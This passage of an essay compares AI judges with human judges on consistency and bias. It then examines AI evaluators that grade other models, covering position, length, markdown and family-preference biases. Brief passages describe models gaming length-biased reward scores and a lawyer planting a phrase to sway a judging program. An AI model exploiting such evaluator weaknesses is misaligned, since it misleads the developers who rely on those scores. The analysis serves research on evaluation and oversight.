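There is strong evidence that judges are inconsistent. In the 1974 experiment, federal judges who read the same files often disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison at all. In his lecture, Posner described a newer experiment in which judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models made no mistakes.

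Bias is harder to prove, but comparable Black and white defendants in Virginia received different sentences, which is good evidence of it. An advocate of AI judges can reasonably start the argument from this evidence.

Many systems also learn from human decisions. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes research that used this to measure differences in sentencing between Chinese provinces. The researchers trained a separate model on each province's criminal judgments, gave every model the same test cases, and compared the sentences they predicted. This method works only because each model picks up its province's habits, and an AI judge trained in the same way would pick them up too.

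### Whether a language model treats like cases alike

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, ran the largest recent comparison of models and people. They gave short case descriptions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions, the models' answers varied far less than people's.

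Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case was an appeal in a war crimes trial before an international tribunal, and it had four versions. The file portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's portrayal did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken the same test behaved like GPT-4o.

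In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its responses sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

Posner and Saran count this against the AI judge, even though it looks like a point in its favor. They argue that experienced judges depart from rules when following them would produce a bad result, and that a model which decides like a student is probably a worse judge. Norton and Rapoport quote this argument in *Cyber-U*, where Norton, a bankruptcy judge, says that if the law and the evidence compel her to set a bad precedent, she will "hold [her] nose and do it".

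Posner and Saran's inference is a weak answer to the claim that AI judges will be more impartial. They treat professional judges as the standard of good judging, when the question is whether those judges' judgement can be trusted. Sympathy can also lead to prejudiced decisions if judges feel it more readily for people like themselves. But the experiment did not vary the defendant's race, so it does not show that GPT-4o was impartial between racial groups. The experiment also had only about eight judges for each version of the case, too few to measure their habits precisely.

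Other experiments found models less consistent. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 15 models at temperature zero, the setting that minimises randomness in the output, and inconsistency still averaged more than 15 per cent on the study's measure. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports significant variation between runs and between models, and one model sometimes refused to answer. These findings are compatible with Katz and Zamir's results, because a model can be erratic but still less so than a group of people.

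Models also disagree with one another. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked several models about "efficient breach", in which, for example, a supplier breaks a contract, compensates the customer in full and still makes more money by selling to someone else. On identical facts, one model recommended breach 3.9 per cent of the time and another every time. Telling models to "act as an attorney" made some more likely to recommend breach and others less likely. If each court chose its own model, the outcome of a case could depend on the model, as it used to depend on the judge.

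Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Kieffaber (2025) compares law with chess, where computers first beat the world champion and later became unbeatable. The comparison is persuasive about skill, but the rules of chess determine who won, and nothing comparable determines whether GPT-4o or the federal judges treated sympathy correctly.

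Consistency also requires deciding which cases are alike, as Alschuler's example of LSD in sugar cubes showed. Katz and Zamir found that people balance legal rules against fairness in the particular case, but the models did not. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Suppose two tenants each miss a deadline, one through carelessness and one because she was in hospital. A model given the first instruction would probably treat them alike, and a model given the second would probably treat them differently.

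### Whether consistency protects disadvantaged groups

Judges became somewhat more consistent under the federal sentencing guidelines, but the average gap between Black and white defendants' sentences grew, partly because of the rule on crack cocaine. A consistent AI judge could do similar harm if it gave too much weight to a fact that is more common in one group.

Language models may also be influenced by facts that should not affect their decisions. In *LLMs on Trial*, every model's decisions showed statistically significant bias on many characteristics, and 14 of the 15 models were significantly unfair overall. The judge's characteristics affected the models' decisions slightly more often than facts about the crime or the people involved. A statistically significant effect can be small, and some will appear by chance when researchers test many characteristics. Still, these results make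 it hard to presume that a model is neutral.

The study also suggests that the bias can come from sources other than court records. Developers who followed Volokh's advice and vetted a model's legal training data could therefore miss biases it had learned from other text.

AI models can be less prone than people to some biases and more prone to others. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* compared five models, including ChatGPT 5 and DeepSeek V3.1, with earlier results for people. The models showed less of the halo effect, in which one good quality, such as a prestigious job, improves someone's opinion of a person's other qualities. But they showed more of the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of a person's character because somebody has wronged them. This could matter in a trial where the court has yet to decide whether anyone was wronged.

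Volokh's contest might not catch such biases, because it rewards opinions that persuade a panel. Suppose the retired judges on the panel find arguments for prison slightly more convincing when a borderline defendant is Black. A program that learns what persuades them will send more Black defendants to prison and win the contest by doing so. Volokh could reply that defendants would be no worse off, since the same retired judges used to decide real cases, and that testing the program on pairs of cases differing only in race would expose the problem. Both points are fair, but they mean that the protection comes from the testing and not from the program's consistency or its success in the contest.

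### Who gains the discretion that judges lose

When guidelines limited judges' discretion, prosecutors gained power because they chose the charges and influenced the recorded facts. An AI judge would also depend on what police, lawyers and clerks put in the file. Lawfare has published an argument for a "law of conservation of judgment", under which AI does not remove the need for human judgement in legal decisions. This resembles the "hydraulic" claim that discretion taken from judges moves to prosecutors.

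People also exercise judgement when they choose a language model and write its instructions. In Rizner and Krzus's experiment, an official who picked the model could have settled the outcome before any dispute arose. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that one sentence in the instructions about whether to apply the law or do justice could change the outcomes of thousands of cases.

The Sentencing Commission also had power over thousands of cases, but it published its tables, and Congress could vote on them. A company can change a model or its hidden instructions without telling anybody. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) objects to judges using language models even as dictionaries, because private interests shape how the models use words.

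Albania's Diella shows why it matters who runs the system, even though it has not replaced the officials who award contracts. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays a report by the investigative network of that name, states that the agency that created Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. These are allegations, but automating decisions would hardly reassure bidders if the government let suspects control the software.

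Advocates reasonably reply that a court can publish an AI judge's instructions, fix the version of the model and record every change, but cannot publish a human judge's private leanings. Volokh also pointed out that sentencing guidelines still leave people to decide facts such as the defendant's role in a crime, and that an AI system could take over this step too. That would leave fewer places for discretion to reappear.

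Concentrating power in one written instruction makes that power easier to monitor, but also gives people more to gain by taking control of it. Volokh himself worried more about hackers and lawyers who exploit glitches than about prejudice. If a lawyer discovered that a certain phrase made the program favour her clients, she could put it in every brief.

### Testing a judge that has no formula

Anyone could read the federal drug sentencing table and see that it treated a gram of crack like 100 grams of powder cocaine. A language model has no such table, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules.

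The opinions that a model writes are not a reliable guide to the basis for its decisions. Posner said in his lecture that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". This could be a legal problem as well as a technical one, since courts must usually give reasons. Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) presents an article on whether that duty limits how far courts may use AI.

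Volokh agrees that an AI judge's explanation might not match how it reached its decision, but answers that human judges often cannot say why they decided as they did either. The possible mismatch still undermines his plan for handling racial disparities. If a program treated Black and white defendants differently, he would have its developers ask it to explain the difference and correct it only if the explanation failed to persuade the evaluators. A program designed to write persuasive opinions might well produce a convincing but false explanation. It would be safer to change the fact cited in the explanation and see whether the decisions change.

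The rest of his test uses a real advantage of software, which can be run on many matched cases. Suppose testers write 1,000 borderline criminal cases, each in two versions that differ only in the defendant's race, and the model chooses between prison and probation for each version. Some pairs will get different answers just because the model is inconsistent, so the testers need to check whether the differences tend to favor one race.

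| | 1,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision for both defendants | 900 | 9,000 |
| Prison only for the Black defendant | 60 | 600 |
| Prison only for the white defendant | 40 | 400 |
| Expected in each of the two rows above if race had no effect | 50 | 500 |
| Typical variation by chance (standard deviation) | 5 | 16 |

In both tests the model sends two more Black defendants than white ones to prison in every hundred pairs. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the smaller test's 60 to 40 about 6 per cent of the time, so that test leaves some doubt. The larger test's split of 600 to 400 is more than six standard deviations from even, which practically rules out chance. A court could run the larger test before using the model and again after every update.

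Volokh thought researchers could not reliably test human judges like this, because a judge who decided the same case twice would notice. Researchers can give the two versions to different judges in a group, as in the 1974 experiment, but that reveals bias in the group rather than in any one judge. Nobody could persuade judges to read thousands of invented files, either.

Matched-pair tests cannot show how much weight a prior arrest should carry, whether the judge is an AI or a human. A model that ignores a stated race might still react to a name, an address or an accent, which testers can also vary if they think of them. Testers must also choose between conflicting measures of fairness, as in the dispute over COMPAS.

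Finding a bias is also easier than getting someone to correct it. Congress took fifteen years to reduce the crack penalties after the Sentencing Commission called them unjustified. Kleinberg and colleagues made their optimism conditional on legal requirements, but the federal government's retreat from disparate impact gives American agencies less reason to look for bias.

In the advocates' favour, a correction to software can reach every courtroom in a day. By contrast, *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* cites evidence that training people to reduce implicit bias generally works for only hours or days. If a legislature required regular tests and published results, and gave someone independent authority to suspend any model that failed the tests, AI judges could be much easier to correct than human ones.

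### One model in every court

If every court used the same model, one mistake by the model would affect everyone in the same position, while a mistake by one human judge affects only that judge's cases.

Suppose 1,000 people a year bring an unusual kind of benefits claim, and each has a different judge with a 10 per cent chance of misreading the rule. About 100 people will wrongly lose. If one model with the same chance of misreading the rule decides all the claims, the expected number of mistakes is still 100, but there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody will wrongly lose and a 10 per cent chance that all 1,000 will.

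Appeals would also protect people less. If three judges make independent mistakes 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least two are wrong about the same case is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent

If a model misreads 10 per cent of cases, three copies of it that always misread the same cases would also be wrong 10 per cent of the time. And if every court made the same mistake, lawyers would have no conflicting rulings to cite.

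Using models from different companies would help only if they made different mistakes. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro grade legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The three models graded in a similar way, but their grades matched those of human graders only weakly, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The human graders hardly agreed with one another about how comprehensive the reasoning was, so this weak match does not prove that the models were wrong. Still, agreement between models from three companies is weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement between three independent people would be. On other questions, such as when to break a contract, models disagree so much that if courts used several, the outcome would again depend on which one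 got the case.

Advocates can reply that human judges share errors too, since they attend similar law schools and follow the same precedents. A mistake that affects 1,000 people in the same way is also easier to notice than 100 scattered ones, and a court that kept good records could reopen every affected case. This second argument is persuasive for errors that leave a trace, such as a misread statute. It is less persuasive for slight, uniform harshness towards one group, which may look normal when there is nothing to compare it with.

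Posner would leave the closest cases to people because he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". People could also argue about a model's ruling, but they would have less to argue with if no other judge had decided a similar case. A court using an AI judge could preserve some disagreement by sending a random sample of its cases to human judges, who would decide them without seeing the model's answer.

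## AI systems that evaluate other AI systems

Courts mostly use AI to advise human judges, but AI developers already rely heavily on AI evaluators, which are AI systems that grade or monitor the work of other AI systems. According to *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), developers use these evaluators to rank models, select the examples that new models learn from, and help decide how to develop a model further.

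The case for AI evaluators resembles the older case for examinations and scorecards. Human graders are expensive and slow, and their results are hard to reproduce. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested set-ups that cost about 0.1 to 1.5 cents per comparison, or $10 to $150 for 10,000. Roosevelt had a similar reason for using examinations when eight thousand men applied to join the New York police. AI evaluators are also meant to hold every answer to the same written standard.

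In Soumik's experiments, the evaluator reads a question and two answers, then replies "A", "B" or "tie" and gives its reasons. One version adds a rubric, a written marking standard for scoring accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5. Other evaluators score one answer at a time. The model still has to interpret a rubric rather than apply it mechanically. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order of a rubric's criteria can affect the verdict and recommends averaging the results over several orders.

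### Favouring an answer because of its place

Position bias is an evaluator's tendency to favour one of two answers because it comes first or second. Researchers detect it by asking for each verdict twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

| Winner when X's answer comes first | Winner when Y's answer comes first | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | 35 |
| Y | Y | 30 |
| X | Y | 30 |
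| Y | X | 5 |

A developer who always put X's answers first would conclude that X wins by 65 to 35, while one who always put Y's first would conclude that Y wins by 60 to 40. The verdict depends on the order in 35 pairs. As in the matched-pair tests for racial bias, random inconsistency would split these pairs about evenly between the last two rows. The actual split of 30 to 5 is more than four standard deviations from even, so this evaluator favours whichever answer comes first.

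Awuni and colleagues ran this test on four older model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of pairs, and in 78.8 per cent when a Gemma model was the evaluator. Random inconsistency alone cannot explain a rate above half, because an evaluator that picks X with probability q in either order gives two different verdicts with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 50 per cent.

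These evaluators chose the first answer 78 per cent of the time, but others favour the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons in which the order of the answers affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. In 794 of them the model chose whichever answer came second, and in one it chose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also favoured the second answer, but by a much smaller margin of 68 to 38. A developer therefore cannot fix the problem by applying the same small penalty to every first answer.

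Newer and larger models can have the problem too. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 55.6 per cent of pairs in one set of long answers when the order of the answers was swapped. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers that contain advertising, found an average error rate of 31 per cent across eight evaluators and 24 per cent for the most stable one.

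Soumik, by contrast, calls position bias negligible in five well-known models, but tested them on pairs of identical answers and allowed them to call a tie. An evaluator can easily pass such a test and still choose by order when two different answers are similar in quality.

The usual remedy is to present each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. In the invented example, X would then win 35 pairs and Y 30, with 35 ties. This removes the advantage of coming first but doubles the number of evaluations. Awuni and colleagues point out that it also discards any real preference the evaluator had in the tied pairs.

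Soumik measured the benefit on 400 comparisons that people had also graded. Swapping alone raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the human graders by 4.7 percentage points. Combining it with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised agreement by 7.5 points for that model, to 71 per cent, and by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, to 69.5 per cent. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were small enough to be due to chance. Some of the improvement may have come from the models calling more ties, since a tie counted as correct when the human graders had called one.

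*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistency is a poor guide to an evaluator's quality, because most of it comes from close pairs, which matter least when ranking models. This is convincing for models of very different quality, but less so when a developer has to choose between two nearly equal ones.

### Favouring length and formatting

Soumik also made 50 pairs in which one answer was nearly three times as long as the other. In other pairs only the formatting differed, with one answer in plain prose and the other in markdown, the code that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. A fair evaluator should have called all of these ties. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the evaluator preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the percentage in which it preferred the shorter or plain one.

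| Evaluator | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +72 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +68 |

Claude's apparent preference for short answers is based on a difference of only six verdicts. The markdown results are more striking, but they are evidence of bias only if the formatting did not improve the answers. Soumik checked this by asking two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while every AI evaluator except GPT-4o preferred it at least 73 per cent of the time. Some preference for markdown may therefore be reasonable, but most of these models favoured it too strongly.

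Developers can reduce an evaluator's preference for length, but doing so does not always improve the evaluator. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models (models that score answers during another model's training) on school mathematics problems. One, AllenAI-Llama-8B, picked the correct answer 81 per cent of the time when that answer was concise but only 56 per cent when it was wordy. A correction raised the second figure to 76 per cent without lowering the first.

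Another reward model, DeBERTa, had the opposite bias. It was right 84 per cent of the time when the correct answer was wordy and about half the time when it was concise. After the correction, it was right about 46 per cent of the time in both cases. It no longer favoured long answers, but it did no better than chance.

### Favouring answers from related models

An AI evaluator can favour its own answers, which is called self-preference, and it can also favour answers from other models in its family. Awuni and colleagues tested for family preference. Evaluators from the four families compared answers to 194 questions, saw each pair in both orders, and gave 9,312 verdicts in total. No evaluator graded its own answers. The table gives the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, counting a tie, or a verdict that reversed when the order changed, as half a win.

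| Answers from | Evaluator from the same family | Average of the other three evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every model family did better with its own evaluator, by about 3 to 8 percentage points. The Qwen and Yi evaluators were equally partial once Awuni and colleagues allowed for how the other evaluators rated each family's answers. Without that adjustment, Qwen would look biased and Yi fair, because the Qwen evaluator gave Qwen's answers 16 points more support than it gave the other families' answers, while the Yi evaluator barely favoured Yi's. But the other evaluators also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly.

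The preference averaged 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking. A preference of this size could easily change the order of two similar models. The four families in the experiment are old, so current evaluators may show a stronger or weaker preference.

Hiding the author's name, as examiners did under the Pendleton Act, would probably not be enough to stop AI evaluators from favouring answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues found that evaluators predicted the wording of these answers much better than the wording of others. Adjusting for this familiarity reduced the estimated preference by 61 per cent. This does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, but if it does, the evaluator is responding to the text itself and could show the preference even when the author's name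 is hidden. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) describes an early attempt to reduce self-preference by changing the style of the answers and the data used in the models' later training.

Developers can also use a panel of evaluators from different model families. Awuni and colleagues cite earlier research in which varied panels did better than single evaluators, but also a newer finding that evaluators' shared mistakes reduce the benefit. Compared with a panel that represented all four families equally, other panels changed the outcome of 18.5 per cent of comparisons. Even a balanced panel may be unfair to a model from a fifth family, because none of the evaluators would come from that family.

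Some apparent self-preference may be a lack of ability. A model that gets a hard question wrong may later approve its own answer because it still cannot see the mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes checking how often the evaluator approves wrong answers from another model of similar ability. Suppose an evaluator prefers its own wrong answer to a better one 40 per cent of the time, and prefers the other model's wrong answer 35 per cent of the time. Only the difference of five percentage points is self-preference. The rest is poor judgement, which hiding the models' names would not improve.

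### Impartial evaluators that judge badly

Removing an evaluator's biases does not give it the knowledge to recognise good work, so developers have to test for that separately. Choosing between two answers by coin flip, for example, favours neither the first answer nor the longer one, but it picks the better answer only half the time.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, ran such a test on AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test consisted of 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one at least two points above the other.

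The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would choose it 77 per cent of the time. Almost all the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest at general tasks.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so the test is a poor way to rank the models. The lowest score, about 41 per cent, could be bad luck. But even Fable 5's result was clearly below the estimate for people.

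Position bias was part of the problem. In the full paper, Baig and colleagues report that reversing the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. They averaged the two orders before scoring each model, so neither position had an advantage. Yet the models most sensitive to order still tended to score worse, perhaps because a model with little idea which proposal is better is more easily swayed by irrelevant details.

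The researchers' preferences are an imperfect standard. Before they discussed the proposals, they agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The 77 per cent figure applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because the choice seemed clear. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had used little computation and no web search. More time might well help both, and Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when set to reason for longer.

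### What carries over from the older reforms

People can shape the information that a rule depends on, as prosecutors did when they recorded 280 grams of crack. Something similar can happen to AI evaluators without anybody intending it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews research in which GPT-4, acting as an evaluator, favoured longer answers of similar quality, which gave wordy models an advantage in rankings. Some reward models also gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text didn't help. If developers train a model on such scores, it will learn to write longer answers, and its scores will rise even if its answers get no better.

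A rubric also reflects its author's values, much as the crack table reflected Congress's view of the drug. If it gives completeness as much weight as accuracy, a long answer with a small mistake may score higher than a short answer with no mistakes, even if the evaluator applies the rubric perfectly. Whoever writes the rubric and chooses the evaluator therefore has the discretion that human graders used to exercise.

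An AI evaluator may not follow its rubric, whereas a scorecard adds up the points exactly as its designers specified. The rubric in *TASTE* instructed models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Yet when two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that they had decided on this basis 42 per cent of the time. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on such pairs by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 pairs.

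The older reforms offer even less guidance about evaluators that share the faults of the models they grade, because the clerks who marked arithmetic papers in 1883 presumably knew the right answers. If a model gives 10 wrong answers and an evaluator with unrelated weaknesses misses a fifth of them, the evaluator approves two. If the evaluator instead shares the misunderstanding behind five of the wrong answers, it approves those five and a fifth of the rest, for a total of six. Swapping the order of the answers would not reveal the shared misunderstanding, because the evaluator would make the same mistake both times.

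Developers can find mistakes that related models share by checking verdicts against independent evidence, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem. Most safety proposals have no known answer, so developers would have to rely on human experts and give them enough time to discuss their disagreements.
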